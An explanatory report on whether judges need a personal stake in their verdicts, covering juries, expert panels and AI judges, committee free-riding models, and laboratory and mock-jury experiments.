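# Do judges need a stake in their verdicts? Juries, expert panels and AI judges

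## What it means to have a stake in a verdict

A deliberative verdict is a decision on a disputed question that one or more judges reach after hearing and weighing reasons. A jury gives one when it finds a defendant guilty, and a medical committee gives one when it rules that a drug is safe enough to sell. A group that reaches such a verdict together is a panel. Jurors are ordinary people whom a court summons for a single case, while members of an expert panel are chosen because they know the subject. A more recent kind of judge, the AI judge, is an AI system, usually a language model, that gives a verdict on a case, an answer or a debate. Several AI judges can also form a panel.

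People often think that jurors and panel members judge more carefully when they must live with the outcome. If they are right, an AI judge's lack of a stake is a reason to distrust its verdicts, since it doesn't have to live with any outcome. But its lack of a stake is a reason to welcome its verdicts if having something to gain mostly makes judges biased. The answer depends largely on what "living with the outcome" means, because the phrase covers several different situations.

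### What AI judges do

Most AI judging is grading. For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4o that it was a teacher grading a quiz. They gave it a question, the correct answer, an incorrect answer and another model's answer, which it marked correct or incorrect. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboards, safety benchmarks and deployment pipelines among the places where developers rely on such verdicts.

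Researchers also use AI judges to settle debates between AI systems. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, each attacks the other's case, and the judge names a winner. Researchers hope the judge can pick the better argument on questions too hard for it to answer unaided.

In legal disputes, an AI judge may advise a human one. The American Arbitration Association, a US body that administers private dispute resolution, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025, according to *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*. The system handles disputes that the parties argue through documents alone. It organises the submissions, summarises each side's claims so that the parties can comment, and drafts an award (the arbitrator's decision). A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and signs it, according to *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* (2026).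 The association also offers a Resolution Simulator, which gives a single party a non-binding simulated decision.

Developers train many of these models using rewards. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to convert corrective information into signals for updating parameters. The "reward" is a number used in this calculation, and the model cannot save or spend it.

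### Four notions of stake

In *Recipes for Public Spheres*, a survey of forums organised for citizens to deliberate on public questions, Fung (2003) argued that having a stake improves judgement. Participants with much at stake invest more energy and resources, he argued, which makes the process more thorough and creative. On the rival "cold" view, people with little at stake are better because they come with open minds. Fung counts any issue that touches participants' welfare or deeply held beliefs as a stake, so a tenant with a freezing flat and a lifelong campaigner against gas heating would both qualify. Narrower notions help to distinguish the tenant, who is personally affected, from the campaigner, who has strong beliefs about the issue.

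A judge has a stake in the result if the judge gains or loses depending on which side wins, as a litigant's business partner would. A judge has a stake in being right if the judge gains or loses depending on whether the verdict is correct, whichever side wins. A forecaster who collects a bonus for each accurate prediction has a stake in being right, and has no financial reason to prefer one prediction to another except its accuracy.

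A judge lives under a verdict when they belong to the community that the decision or its rule binds, and so may bear its effects. Jurors in a murder trial do so only to a small degree, because the same criminal law governs them but none of them will serve the sentence. Members of a residents' assembly that sets its own parking charges do so to a greater degree, because they pay those charges whenever they park.

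In this report, accountability means that the judge expects to have to justify the verdict to others. Bornstein and McCabe (2005), in *Jurors of the Absurd?*, presume that real jurors feel accountable because they face the litigants in open court, answer to the judge, and may be polled by the lawyers afterwards. The word is often used more broadly. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on managing intelligence analysts, define accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. They distinguish process accountability, under which superiors examine how an analyst reached a conclusion, from outcome accountability, under which superiors examine whether the conclusion was true. This report treats a reward for true conclusions as a stake in being right rather than as accountability, because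 a judge could collect it without explaining anything.

A consequential verdict is one that affects somebody, whether or not it affects the judge. Bornstein and McCabe needed this idea because they were asking whether mock trials, in which volunteers judge an imaginary defendant, can stand in for real ones. They distinguished the effects of a real verdict, which can send a defendant to prison or impose heavy damages, from the burdens of serving on a real jury, such as weeks away from normal life for very little pay. Those burdens give jurors no stake in the verdict, because they are the same whether the jury convicts or acquits, and whether it does so rightly or wrongly.

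Fung similarly treats participants' stakes and a forum's influence on public decisions as separate design choices. With AI judges, stakes and influence can be completely separate. Gupta and colleagues told AI judges that low scores would lead to the retraining or shutdown of the model under evaluation, so the stated consequences fell only on that model, not on the judges.

### The boiler case

Suppose a block of twenty flats has an old gas boiler. The residents' association wants a new one and the landlord does not. Under the building's rules, the landlord must replace the boiler if it is failing, and a panel decides, on the balance of probabilities, whether it is. A new boiler costs £60,000. The landlord pays half, and the households pay the rest at £1,500 each. If the boiler is failing and is not replaced, each household will spend about £4,000 on electric heating and repairs. The landlord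 is selling the building in the spring and so will not have to pay for a later breakdown. Panel members vote in secret and give no reasons unless their terms of appointment require otherwise.

A resident who intends to stay has to live with the verdict and has a stake in being right, because either mistake costs money. Replacing a sound boiler wastes £1,500, while keeping a failing one costs £4,000, which is £2,500 more than replacing it. Because the second mistake costs more, the resident also has a slight stake in the result. If the chance that the boiler is failing is *p*, keeping it costs the resident £4,000 × *p* on average, while replacing it always costs £1,500, so replacement is cheaper on average once *p* passes 0.375. Between 0.375 and 0.5, the resident would be better off financially with a new boiler, but the building's rule favours the landlord. A neighbour who is moving out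 next month, and would still have to pay the £1,500, has a stake in keeping the old boiler whatever its condition.

Whatever the boiler's condition, the landlord would lose £30,000 if the panel orders a replacement and, because of the sale, nothing if it does not. The landlord does not live in the building but still lives under the verdict in the sense defined above, because the order binds the landlord directly. The firm that would sell the new boiler has the opposite stake in the result. It would profit from a replacement even if the old boiler was sound, and the order would require nothing of it.

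The case could instead go to an inspector from another town. A year later, engineers will open up the old boiler, wherever it is by then, and establish whether it was failing on the day of the verdict. The inspector earns £500 if the verdict matches the engineers' finding and nothing otherwise. The case could also go to an outsider who receives a flat fee and must publish reasons for the decision, or to an AI system that reads the file and returns a verdict.

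| Judge | Stake in the result | Stake in being right | Living under the verdict | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident who stays | Slight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Landlord | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Boiler seller | Yes | No | No | No |
| Inspector with accuracy pay | No | Yes | No | No |
| Outsider who publishes reasons | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI system | No | No | No | No |

The verdict is equally consequential in every row because the same order affects the same landlord and twenty households. Real cases can mix the kinds of stake that the rows separate. An outsider whose published reasons later look foolish may lose future appointments, which adds a stake in being right, and a landlord who has to publish reasons still has £30,000 at stake.

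### Care, accuracy and impartiality

People hope that a stake will bring care, accuracy and impartiality, which are three different things. Care is the effort a judge puts into finding and weighing the evidence. Accuracy is the correctness of the verdict. A judge is impartial if only the merits of the case move the judge towards either side.

A judge can have any one of these without the other two. The boiler seller may spend a weekend searching the service records for signs of wear and then wrongly vote for a replacement, in which case the seller is careful but neither accurate nor impartial. If the seller instead votes for a replacement without opening the file, and the boiler happens to be cracked, the verdict is accurate but neither careful nor impartial. An outsider who decides by tossing a fair coin is impartial, but ignores the evidence and will often be wrong.

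Verdicts that are right by luck are a practical problem for anyone who wants to reward judges. Tetlock and Mellers warn that an agency that pays only for accuracy may reward analysts who "play fast and loose with evidence" and got lucky on a few big calls. If it pays only for rigorous method, analysts may put their effort into looking rigorous. Bornstein and McCabe draw a similar distinction between process and outcome in jury research. Mock jurors might work less hard than real ones, or they might convict at a different rate, and evidence of one does not establish the other.

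Accuracy is the easiest of the three to score where there is an answer key, a trusted record of the correct verdict. Even then researchers usually check an AI grader against people. In the quiz-grading work, two of the researchers marked a sample of 235 answers themselves, and the AI judge agreed with one of them 90.2% of the time and with the other 86.0%. Some of that agreement would arise by luck, so they also computed Cohen's kappa,

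κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate to expect from chance. Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it came to 0.814 and 0.733. The correction can matter far more than that. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 AI judge models and 541,000 judgements, puts the gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement at 33 to 41 percentage points for every model in the study. And neither figure measures care, because a grader may agree with people for shallow reasons.

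Impartiality requires more than having no stake. The outsider in the boiler case gains nothing from either side but may still dislike landlords. AI judges have other lapses, such as position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the list. In *Reliability without Validity*, models that gave the same verdict when asked again often had severe position bias, so a judge can be consistently unfair.

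### What a present AI judge does not have

The AI system's row in the table is based partly on law. The Law Commission of England and Wales explains in *AI and the Law* (2025) that legal personality commonly includes the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. AI systems currently lack this status. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, likewise concluded in July 2026 that an AI system can neither owe duties nor incur liability, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Leibo and colleagues write that without property rights, AI systems "have nothing to lose". An AI judge that gets the boiler wrong therefore can't lose money or be sued.

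Legislators could change this. A river in New Zealand and temples in India already have a form of legal personality. One argument for extending this status to AI, according to the Law Commission paper, is that systems that can be held liable might have an incentive to avoid liability. The paper also counts against it the difficulty of letting an AI system hold funds to pay a claim.

The ruling does not bind the AI judge either, since it has no flat to heat and no share of the bill. (A model that grades other models may later be graded in the same way, which bears on role-reversibility, the principle that those who judge should be open to judgement by the same process.) Reward does not usually give the judge a stake in the ruling either. While developers train a judge by reward, its practice verdicts earn scores that shape how it judges later. Once the judge is at work, usually nobody scores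 its verdicts and its parameters stay as they are. A developer could collect those verdicts, score them and train the model further. The judge's position would then be closer to the inspector's, if a change in parameters counts as a gain or a loss at all.

Accountability is the least clear-cut entry. An AI judge can give reasons on request and can be told in a prompt that a reviewer will read them, but if the reasons are bad, the people around the system have to answer for them. According to the taskforce, professionals can be liable for failing to check an AI tool's output. The American Arbitration Association accepts that its AI Arbitrator does not have professional responsibility or institutional accountability in the way a human does, and leaves responsibility for the final award with the arbitrator who signs it.

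## Why a stake should buy effort, and why a shared stake buys less

Economists who study committees usually assume that paying attention takes effort. A juror has to follow days of testimony, and a member of a hiring committee has to read every application. Other people can't easily tell whether a judge has done this work. Gerardi and Yariv (2007), in *Information Acquisition in Committees*, note that jurors would have a hard time proving they had listened. If the work is tiring and hard for others to check, a judge who gains nothing from a correct verdict has no reason to do it, and a stake in being right provides one. But the same reasoning implies that a stake motivates each judge much less when several judges share it.

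### When study is worth its cost

Suppose a judge must choose between two verdicts that look equally likely to be correct. A judge who doesn't study the evidence can only guess, and will be right half the time. Studying raises the judge's accuracy to 0.8 and costs 1 unit of effort. Let *S* be the stake, meaning how much better off the judge is if the verdict is correct. Let *P* be the chance that this judge's vote decides the verdict, *G* the gain in accuracy from studying, and *C* the cost. Studying is worthwhile if

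*S* × *P* × *G* > *C*.

The three terms on the left multiply because studying benefits the judge only if it changes the verdict. For that to happen, the judge's vote has to decide the verdict, and the evidence has to turn a wrong vote into a right one. *Voting with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim, 2015) derives the same condition for majority votes. The condition assumes that all the members want the correct verdict, care about nothing else except the cost of studying, and estimate *P* and *G* correctly.

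A lone judge always decides, so *P* is 1. The gain in accuracy is 0.3, so the judge will study if the stake is above 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3.

If the judge sits on a panel of three that decides by majority, and the other two have studied, the judge's vote affects the verdict only when those two disagree. One of them is then right and the other wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The stake must now exceed 1 ÷ (0.32 × 0.3), or about 10.4.

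In a panel of eleven, one vote matters only if the other ten split five against five. For a panel of 2*m* + 1 members who each have accuracy *a*, the chance of an even split among the others is

*P* = *W* × (*a*(1 − *a*))ᵐ,

where *W* is the number of ways to divide 2*m* people into *m* who are right and *m* who are wrong. With ten others, *W* is 252 and *P* is 0.026. The stake must exceed about 126, which is 38 times what a lone judge needs.

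The inspector in the boiler case, who earns £500 for a correct verdict, shows what this means in money. Working alone, the inspector would put up with as much as £150 worth of effort to study the boiler. If three inspectors each earn £500 when their majority verdict is correct, studying is worth £48 to each of them. With eleven inspectors it is worth about £4, although the total bonus has risen to £5,500. (Paying each inspector for their own vote would restore the £150, which is the attraction of individual scoring.)

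### Free riding

A correct verdict benefits everyone who has a stake in it, including panel members who did nothing to reach it. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and they say that people who leave the work of providing it to others are free riding.

Suppose a correct verdict on the boiler is worth 5 units to each of the twenty households, and studying raises a resident's chance of being right from 50% to 80%. A resident judging alone would study, because the expected gain of 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 units exceeds the 1 unit of effort it takes. In a panel of three residents with the same stakes, nobody studies. Even if the other two are only guessing, they split half the time, and the third vote matters only then, so studying is worth just 0.75 units to the third resident. The panel is therefore right only 50% of the time. The third member's study would have been worth 0.75 units to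 every household, or 15 units in all.

*Appointed learning for the common good* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2022) traces the argument to Anthony Downs, who applied it to voters in 1957. An older and more optimistic tradition goes back to the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, whose jury theorem of 1785 holds that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. The theorem takes each voter's accuracy as given. If accuracy depends on effort, and effort on the size of the group, adding members may no longer help. Condorcet seems to have suspected this himself. *Ignorance and Bias in Collective Decisions* (Elbittar, Gomberg and colleagues, 2014) quotes a passage in which he doubted that a very large assembly could consist of very enlightened people.

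Free riding is often only partial. As some members stop studying, the votes split more evenly, and anyone who still studies is more likely to cast the deciding vote. The panel settles where studying and guessing are equally worthwhile, with each member studying some of the time. The table shows this for the worked example, with a stake of 50 for every member.

| Panel size | Stake needed for everyone to study | How often each member studies at a stake of 50 | Accuracy of the majority verdict |
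|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 10.4 | 100% | 90% |
| 5 | 21.7 | 100% | 94% |
| 7 | 40.7 | 100% | 97% |
| 11 | 126 | 80% | 96% |
| 21 | 1,641 | 51% | 93% |

The panel of 21 is less accurate than the panel of seven, but still far more accurate than one diligent judge. So a panel's verdict can be at least as good as an individual's even when each member takes less care.

### Choosing a size and a voting rule

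Koriyama and Szentes (2007), in *A Resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, report that Mukhopadhaya (2003) found the same pattern in numerical examples, where large juries whose members study only some of the time can do worse than small juries whose members always study. Koriyama and Szentes proved that the best committee is the largest one in which everybody still studies, or has one member more. They also proved that any committee larger than the best does better than one that is two members smaller than the best, even after counting the effort of studying. An organiser who doesn't know the ideal size should therefore choose too many members rather than too few.

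The proof that oversized committees lose little assumes that the value of extra evidence falls quickly in a particular way. Koriyama and Szentes show that this assumption fails when each piece of evidence points to one verdict or the other with fixed reliability, as in the worked example. The best panel size in the table is seven, and the panel of 21 is slightly less accurate than even the panel of five. This is partly because members who haven't studied still vote, and their guesses dilute the informed votes.

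Judges can also choose how much of a file to read, and *The Condorcet Jury Theorem with Information Acquisition* (2021) models committees whose members make that choice. Each member studies less in a larger committee, but when the two verdicts look equally good at the outset, adding members never reduces the committee's total evidence. Whether a very large committee becomes almost certain to be right depends on how much effort the first few minutes of study take. If even a glance at the file takes real effort, accuracy stops short of certainty, however many people join.

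The voting rule also affects effort, because it determines how often one vote matters. Persico (2004) showed in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* that requiring unanimity, or a very large majority, to overturn the status quo can be best only if each member's evidence is accurate enough. On a jury of twelve that must be unanimous to convict, one juror's vote to convict matters only if the other eleven also vote to convict. If the defendant is guilty and each juror independently votes correctly with probability 0.8, the other eleven all vote to convict about 9% of the time. With an accuracy of 0.95, they do so 57% of the time. When the evidence is unclear, a juror under a unanimity rule can therefore reasonably expect someone else to block a conviction, and has little reason to concentrate.

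Persico considered only rules that count votes against a threshold. Gerardi and Yariv allowed any rule that turns members' reports into a decision. They found that, for many combinations of how much effort evidence takes to gather and how accurate it is, the best rule sometimes returns a verdict other than the one the reports support. The organiser commits to this rule in advance, even though it wastes some evidence, because it can make each report affect the decision more often.

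A crude way to do this would be to draw one of eleven votes at random and make it the verdict. Each vote would then decide the verdict with probability 1/11 instead of 0.026, and the stake needed for everyone to study would fall from 126 to 37. But the verdict would be only as accurate as a single juror. Gerardi and Yariv's organiser looks for distortions that induce more effort with less loss of accuracy. A court seems unlikely to adopt such a rule, because it would have to announce a verdict that its jurors' reports did not support.

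Paying committee members is a less awkward remedy. Gersbach and colleagues combine a small committee with payments that depend on the margin of the vote, so the organiser doesn't need to know the right answer or how each member voted. They assume that members vote as their evidence suggests, rather than agreeing to vote the same way to collect the money.

### What deliberation changes

Juries and committees talk before they vote, but talking does not remove free riding. It lets members pool their evidence, so a well-informed member can persuade the rest instead of being outvoted by people who are guessing. Koriyama and Szentes assume perfect pooling, and free riding remains. In the worked example, once two members have studied and shared their findings, the group is right 80% of the time. A third member's evidence raises this to 89.6%. The gain of 0.096 equals the 0.32 × 0.3 that the third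 member could expect from a silent vote, so talking gives that member no stronger reason to study.

Disagreement can do more to encourage effort. If one member of a three-person boiler panel always sides with the landlord and another always sides with the tenants, whatever the evidence, their votes cancel and the third member decides alone. The stake needed to make that member study drops from 10.4 back to 3.3. But the verdict is right only 80% of the time instead of 90%, because two of the three votes now carry no information.

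Cai (2003) studied disagreement in a more general model, in which members with different preferences gather evidence through their own effort and the average of their reports sets the policy. According to Gerardi and Yariv, the best committee in that model has a finite size, which can rise or fall as members' preferences grow further apart. This suggests some disagreement may be useful even among people who would each like to tilt the result.

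### What people do in the laboratory

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the effort condition on 406 University of Pittsburgh students. A computer assigned each group a red or a blue jar, and the members voted on its colour. Everyone in the group earned 100 points, worth a dollar, if the majority was right. Before voting, each member could give up 8 points to see a ball from the jar, which matched the jar's colour 70% of the time.

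In a group of three where the others buy, seeing a ball is worth 0.42 × 0.2 × 100 = 8.4 points, just above its price, so everyone should buy. In a group of seven it is never worth more than 6.25 points, so nobody should. Students actually bought 58% of the time in groups of three, 51% in groups of seven and 46% in groups of thirteen, a decline that was not statistically significant. Groups of three were right 64.5% of the time and groups of thirteen 76%. If students had calculated perfectly, accuracy would have fallen from 78% in groups of three to 50% in groups of thirteen.

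Free riding did appear when the ball always matched the jar. Purchases then fell from 81.5% in groups of three to 55.6% in groups of seven, close to the theoretical 82.5% and 44.7%. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that free riding may be easier to understand when the evidence has no noise. With noisy evidence, many students may have behaved as if they were deciding alone, since a lone judge should pay up to 20 points for a ball. This can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't account for the students in groups of three who failed to buy at 8 points, or for students buying 27% of the time at 25 points.

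Elbittar and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Mexico City, in which the price of a ball varied from person to person and members could abstain. Under majority rule, students bought evidence 33% of the time in committees of three and of seven, compared with theoretical rates of 56% and 39%. Under a unanimity rule, they bought it 27% of the time in both sizes. More than 60% of the majority-rule members who had bought nothing still voted, though they could have abstained and left the decision to people with evidence. Elbittar and colleagues attribute this to hunches, and classified about 40% of their students as people who vote on a hunch instead of paying for evidence. If they are right, a stake will do little to make such judges seek evidence, because someone who already feels sure of the answer doesn't expect evidence to improve their accuracy.

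Neither experiment found much free riding when the evidence was noisy, but the prize for a correct decision was only a dollar in Pittsburgh and about 67 US cents in Mexico City. Students might weigh more carefully whether to study the evidence if doing so meant weeks of tedious reading instead of giving up a few cents.

Being in a group may also change how carefully people judge for reasons unrelated to free riding. *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 254 participants that ruled out free riding. Participants guessed which of two equally likely states was true, and earned $2 for a correct guess. While they waited, a display showed the probability of each state, which became more informative over time. Waiting cost 40 cents a minute. Some participants decided alone and others in groups of three, under either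 majority or unanimity rule. All the members of a group saw the same display, paid the same cost and received the same payment, so nobody could leave the work to the others. In theory, individuals and groups should all have stopped waiting when one state reached a probability of 81%.

| | Probability on the display at the decision | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 81% | 39 seconds |
| Individuals | 77% | 34 seconds |
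| Majority rule | 73% | 23 seconds |
| Unanimity rule | 82% | 47 seconds |

The unanimity result is largely mechanical, because a unanimous group has to wait for its most demanding member. When Reshidi and colleagues combined individuals' decisions into imaginary groups of three, those groups behaved almost the same way as the real unanimous ones. Real majority groups, however, were hastier than the imaginary ones. One possible explanation they offer is that people like to have a say, and they hurry to vote because the third person to decide under majority rule has no influence. Another is that members expect their colleagues to settle for weaker evidence as time passes, and so see less point in holding out. The published version, *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2025), also reports faster and less accurate decisions under majority rule.

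In further sessions, participants had to choose their waiting time in advance. Individuals chose 42 seconds on average, when 30 would have been best. So with the same stake, similar people gathered too little evidence when they could stop at any moment and too much when they had to commit beforehand.

A group can also vote to commit itself to gathering evidence. Figueroa, Guerra and Silva (2026), in *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions*, argue from theory and an experiment that people can be more willing to vote for public information than to pay for it individually. A committee that votes to commission a report may therefore be better informed than one that relies on its members to do the reading.

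### Duty, conscience and curiosity

Bhattacharya and colleagues described their task in neutral language, without mentioning juries or elections, because they did not want to trigger motives such as civic duty. A court does the opposite. It has jurors swear an oath and seats them across the room from the defendant. The effort condition has no term for what this does to a person, but it is easy to add one:

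*S* × *P* × *G* + *D* > *C*,

where *D* is the satisfaction of having done the job properly, or the guilt that the judge avoids. *D* does not shrink as the panel grows. In the worked example, a juror whose sense of duty is worth more than 1 unit will study in a panel of any size, with or without a stake.

Conscience can also act as an undiluted stake. A juror may expect to feel terrible about having voted to convict an innocent person, even if the other eleven voted the same way and one vote would have changed nothing. That juror cares about their own vote being right, so *P* drops out of the calculation. A resident who cares about the neighbours might count the benefit to all twenty households, which multiplies *S*. Curiosity affects the other side of the inequality. A boiler enthusiast may enjoy reading the service records, in which case studying them is no burden.

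Motives like these could explain why students in large groups bought evidence that was not worth its price to them, but so could overestimating *P*. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite an experiment by Duffy and Tavits (2008) in which many voters greatly overestimated the chance that their own vote would be decisive. We can't tell from the purchases alone which explanation is right, and the difference matters most for judges who have no stake. Overestimating *P* can't make such a judge study, because *P* multiplied by a stake of zero is still zero. The outsider who judges the boiler for a flat fee will open the file only out of duty or curiosity, or because somebody is going to read the reasons for the verdict.

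## Do people judge differently when the verdict is real?

A judge's sense of duty probably depends on the verdict's consequences. Jurors who could send somebody to prison have a stronger reason to listen than mock jurors, whose defendant is fictional. Yet much of what researchers know about juries comes from mock trials, because courts almost never let researchers into real jury rooms.

In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the US Supreme Court considered mock-jury studies suggesting that juries convict more readily when opponents of the death penalty can't serve. As Bornstein and McCabe recount, the majority discounted the studies partly because the participants had not sworn an oath to decide the fate of an actual defendant.

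### Five experiments with juries

Researchers can test this objection by persuading mock jurors that their verdict will count, or by seating a second jury at a real trial and telling it that its verdict will not count. Persuading real jurors that their verdict doesn't count would be grossly unfair to the defendant. Bornstein and McCabe found only five jury experiments that had used either of the first two methods.

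Diamond and Zeisel (1974) arranged for three juries to hear each of ten criminal trials in a federal court in Illinois. One was the real jury. Another consisted of people drawn at random from the jury pool, and the third of people the lawyers had rejected. All three sat through the whole trial, received the normal juror's fee and deliberated in separate rooms. The two shadow juries, which knew their verdicts would not affect the defendant, tended to convict more often than the real one.

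Real jurors may demand stronger proof when somebody's liberty depends on the verdict. But the lawyers had kept people they thought unfavourable to their side off the real juries, so the juries differed in membership as well as in whether their verdicts counted. Ten trials are also too few to settle the matter.

In all three experiments in *Guilty or Not Guilty?*, Wilson and Donnerstein (1977) found that students convicted more often when they thought the case was real. The students judged another student who had allegedly stolen an exam and passed on the questions. Some believed their judgement would decide what happened to the accused, while others knew they were taking part in research.

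One possible explanation is that the defendants in Illinois faced much harsher penalties than a student accused of stealing an exam. Kaplan and Krupa (1986), in *Severe Penalties Under the Control of Others Can Reduce Guilt Verdicts*, tested this idea by having 215 psychology students judge a fellow student accused of cheating. They varied the strength of the evidence, the range of penalties, whether the students or an authority would choose the penalty, and whether the students thought their decision was binding. According to the study's abstract, students who thought the case was real were more likely to convict. Bornstein and McCabe instead list the experiment as finding no overall effect, and report that thinking the case was real increased convictions only when the evidence was weak and the students controlled the punishment. Convictions were rarest when students believed their votes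 counted and an authority controlled a severe penalty.

Kerr and colleagues (1979) did the most to make a false case convincing. They told students the university was trying out a new disciplinary system, and that a vandalism case had come from a nearby campus because of heavy publicity there. An actor played the co-chairman of the disciplinary committee. Another posed as a juror and was sent home after admitting to having read about the case. A comparison group knew its decision would have no effect. The two groups did not differ significantly in their verdicts, before or after deliberation, or in the sentences they recommended.

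Suggs and Berman (1979) asked students to choose a penalty for plagiarism. Some heard that the case was hypothetical. Others heard that the head of department had a real case to resolve and would consider their opinions, without promising to follow them. On average, the two groups chose equally severe penalties.

### Conviction rates and care

A change in the conviction rate may reflect a different standard of proof and not a change in care. Let *F* be the harm of convicting an innocent person and *A* the harm of acquitting a guilty one. A juror who wants to minimise expected harm should convict when the probability of guilt exceeds

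*F* / (*F* + *A*).

If a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, jurors should convict only when they think the probability of guilt is at least 90%. MacCoun (2005), in *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, a reply to Bornstein and McCabe, points out that a false acquittal, like a false conviction, does more harm in a real trial. If both harms become a hundred times larger, the threshold stays at 90%, although people often expect it to rise because a real innocent person may go to prison.

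Studies that vary the size of the penalty have a similar problem. Vidmar (1972) found that mock jurors acquitted most often when their only options were first-degree murder and not guilty. Freedman and colleagues (1994) objected that the law often requires more evidence for a more serious charge, so the jurors may have acquitted because they thought the evidence was insufficient, not because the penalty was harsh. When Freedman's team made the charges equally hard to prove, harsher penalties did not reduce convictions.

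Other measures are better indicators of how carefully people judge. In Wilson and Donnerstein's third experiment, students who thought the case was real remembered more of the evidence. In their first, the attractiveness of the defendant's character affected judgements of guilt only among students who knew the case was hypothetical. This suggests that believing the case was real made students more impartial about guilt, though character still affected the punishments that both groups recommended. The defendant's physical attractiveness made no difference to either group.

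In the plagiarism experiment, students who thought their opinions might count chose milder penalties when they had heard mitigating testimony. Students judging a hypothetical case showed no reliable response to it. The first group gave the testimony similar weight whether it came from the accused or from somebody else, although a careful judge might have trusted the accused less.

Kerr and colleagues found no such differences. Their two groups deliberated for about the same time and applied similar standards of reasonable doubt. A 45-minute limit may have hidden some of the effect on deliberation, since jurors with a real case might otherwise have argued longer.

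### Who believed the story

Much depends on whether the students who were meant to believe their verdict was real did believe it. Most were earning credit for a psychology course and had good reason to be suspicious. When Suggs and Berman asked them, only 30% had no doubt that the plagiarism case was real, while 53% had some doubt, 15% had strong doubts and 1% were sure it was invented. Also, 64% doubted that their opinions would affect the decision.

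Kaplan and Krupa excluded only three students for seeing through the deception, but they may have asked for general comments instead of asking directly whether students believed the story. Wilson and Donnerstein did not report checking whether participants believed it. Of the 108 jurors in Kerr's study who were supposed to believe the case was real, seven expressed suspicion or misunderstood the story, but those seven said they had still treated the case as real in case it was.

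If people who are told their decision is real don't believe it, they are in much the same position as mock jurors. That could explain why Suggs and Berman found no overall difference in penalties. It doesn't explain Kerr's results well, because those jurors rated their decision as significantly more important for the defendant than the mock jurors did. Kerr's experiment, which had the most convincing deception, therefore gives little support to the idea that real consequences change how people judge. But a campus vandalism case is very different from a murder trial, and only Kerr's experiment and the Illinois one let jurors deliberate.

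### A test without deception

MacCoun noted in 2005 that nobody had tested this question on jurors since 1986. Cahoy and Ding (2006), in *The Stakes Matter*, then attached real consequences to an imaginary case. They asked business students to calculate the damages in a patent dispute by answering six questions, each with one legally correct answer. One group's answers had no consequences. For the other group, the experimenter put $100 on a table and explained that the Make-A-Wish Foundation, a children's charity, would receive all of it if a randomly chosen answer was correct. The further that answer was from the correct figure, the more of the money would go instead to a student recruited outside the building. In a second experiment, the money the charity lost bought coffee that the researchers threw away. The students answering the questions gained nothing in either experiment.

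Each form also showed how popular each answer had supposedly been with earlier jurors. Cahoy and Ding analysed three questions on which the most popular answer was wrong, but dropped one from the first experiment because its wording was ambiguous.

| Question | Correct without consequences | Correct with charity money at stake |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, question 5 | 36% | 64% |
| First experiment, question 6 | 44% | 61% |
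| Second experiment, question 3 | 30% | 47% |
| Second experiment, question 5 | 36% | 59% |
| Second experiment, question 6 | 42% | 56% |

The groups had between 25 and 33 students each, and Cahoy and Ding tested the differences as if the rates in the first column were known exactly. With an ordinary test that allows for chance in both groups, only the first difference is statistically significant, and only barely. But all five differences are in the same direction, and in the second experiment students averaged 1.6 correct answers out of three with the money at stake and 1.1 without it. Students with money at stake also copied the crowd less often. On question 5, 28% of them gave the popular wrong answer, compared with 52% of the other group.

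With 28 students and six questions in the first experiment, a completely wrong answer cost the charity only about 60 cents on average, so the students can hardly have worked harder because they had calculated the expected benefit to sick children. They may have felt responsible for the money whatever the odds, much like the juror who feels responsible for the verdict despite the other eleven votes. The explanation at the blackboard may also have helped by making it obvious that somebody would check the answers.

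In the second experiment, the improvement was significant only among students who scored high on a questionnaire about socially desirable behaviour. Cahoy and Ding take this as a sign that these students cared about other people. But the questionnaire measures how much people describe themselves in ways that win approval, so the students may have wanted to look good to the experimenter.

Shadow juries would make a more realistic test. Ross (2024) argues in *Mock juries, real trials* for reviving them to study deliberation, which the law keeps hidden in real cases. Ross cites an Oxford project that seated shadow juries at thirty trials half a century ago, and a more recent experiment in Korea. Researchers could choose the shadow jurors from people already called for jury service, which would remove some of the differences in membership that complicate the Illinois results. They still couldn't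 record the real jury, so they could compare the two juries' verdicts but not how carefully each discussed the evidence.

### Hot and cold deliberation

Citizens' forums are another source of evidence, because some have power over policy and others have none. Fung preferred "hot" deliberation, in which participants have much at stake, to the "cold" kind. Besides extra effort, he expected it to attract more people, keep them involved for longer and produce decisions that they would fight to see carried out. But he knew of no evidence about which kind works better.

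In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2024) tested whether people reason better when they expect their forum to influence policy. They suspected that this influence might instead make reasoning worse, by tempting members to manoeuvre for the option they already preferred. The 2004 British Columbia Citizens' Assembly was drafting a referendum question on the voting system, and near the end its members came under pressure to join a consensus so that the assembly would have more influence on the vote.

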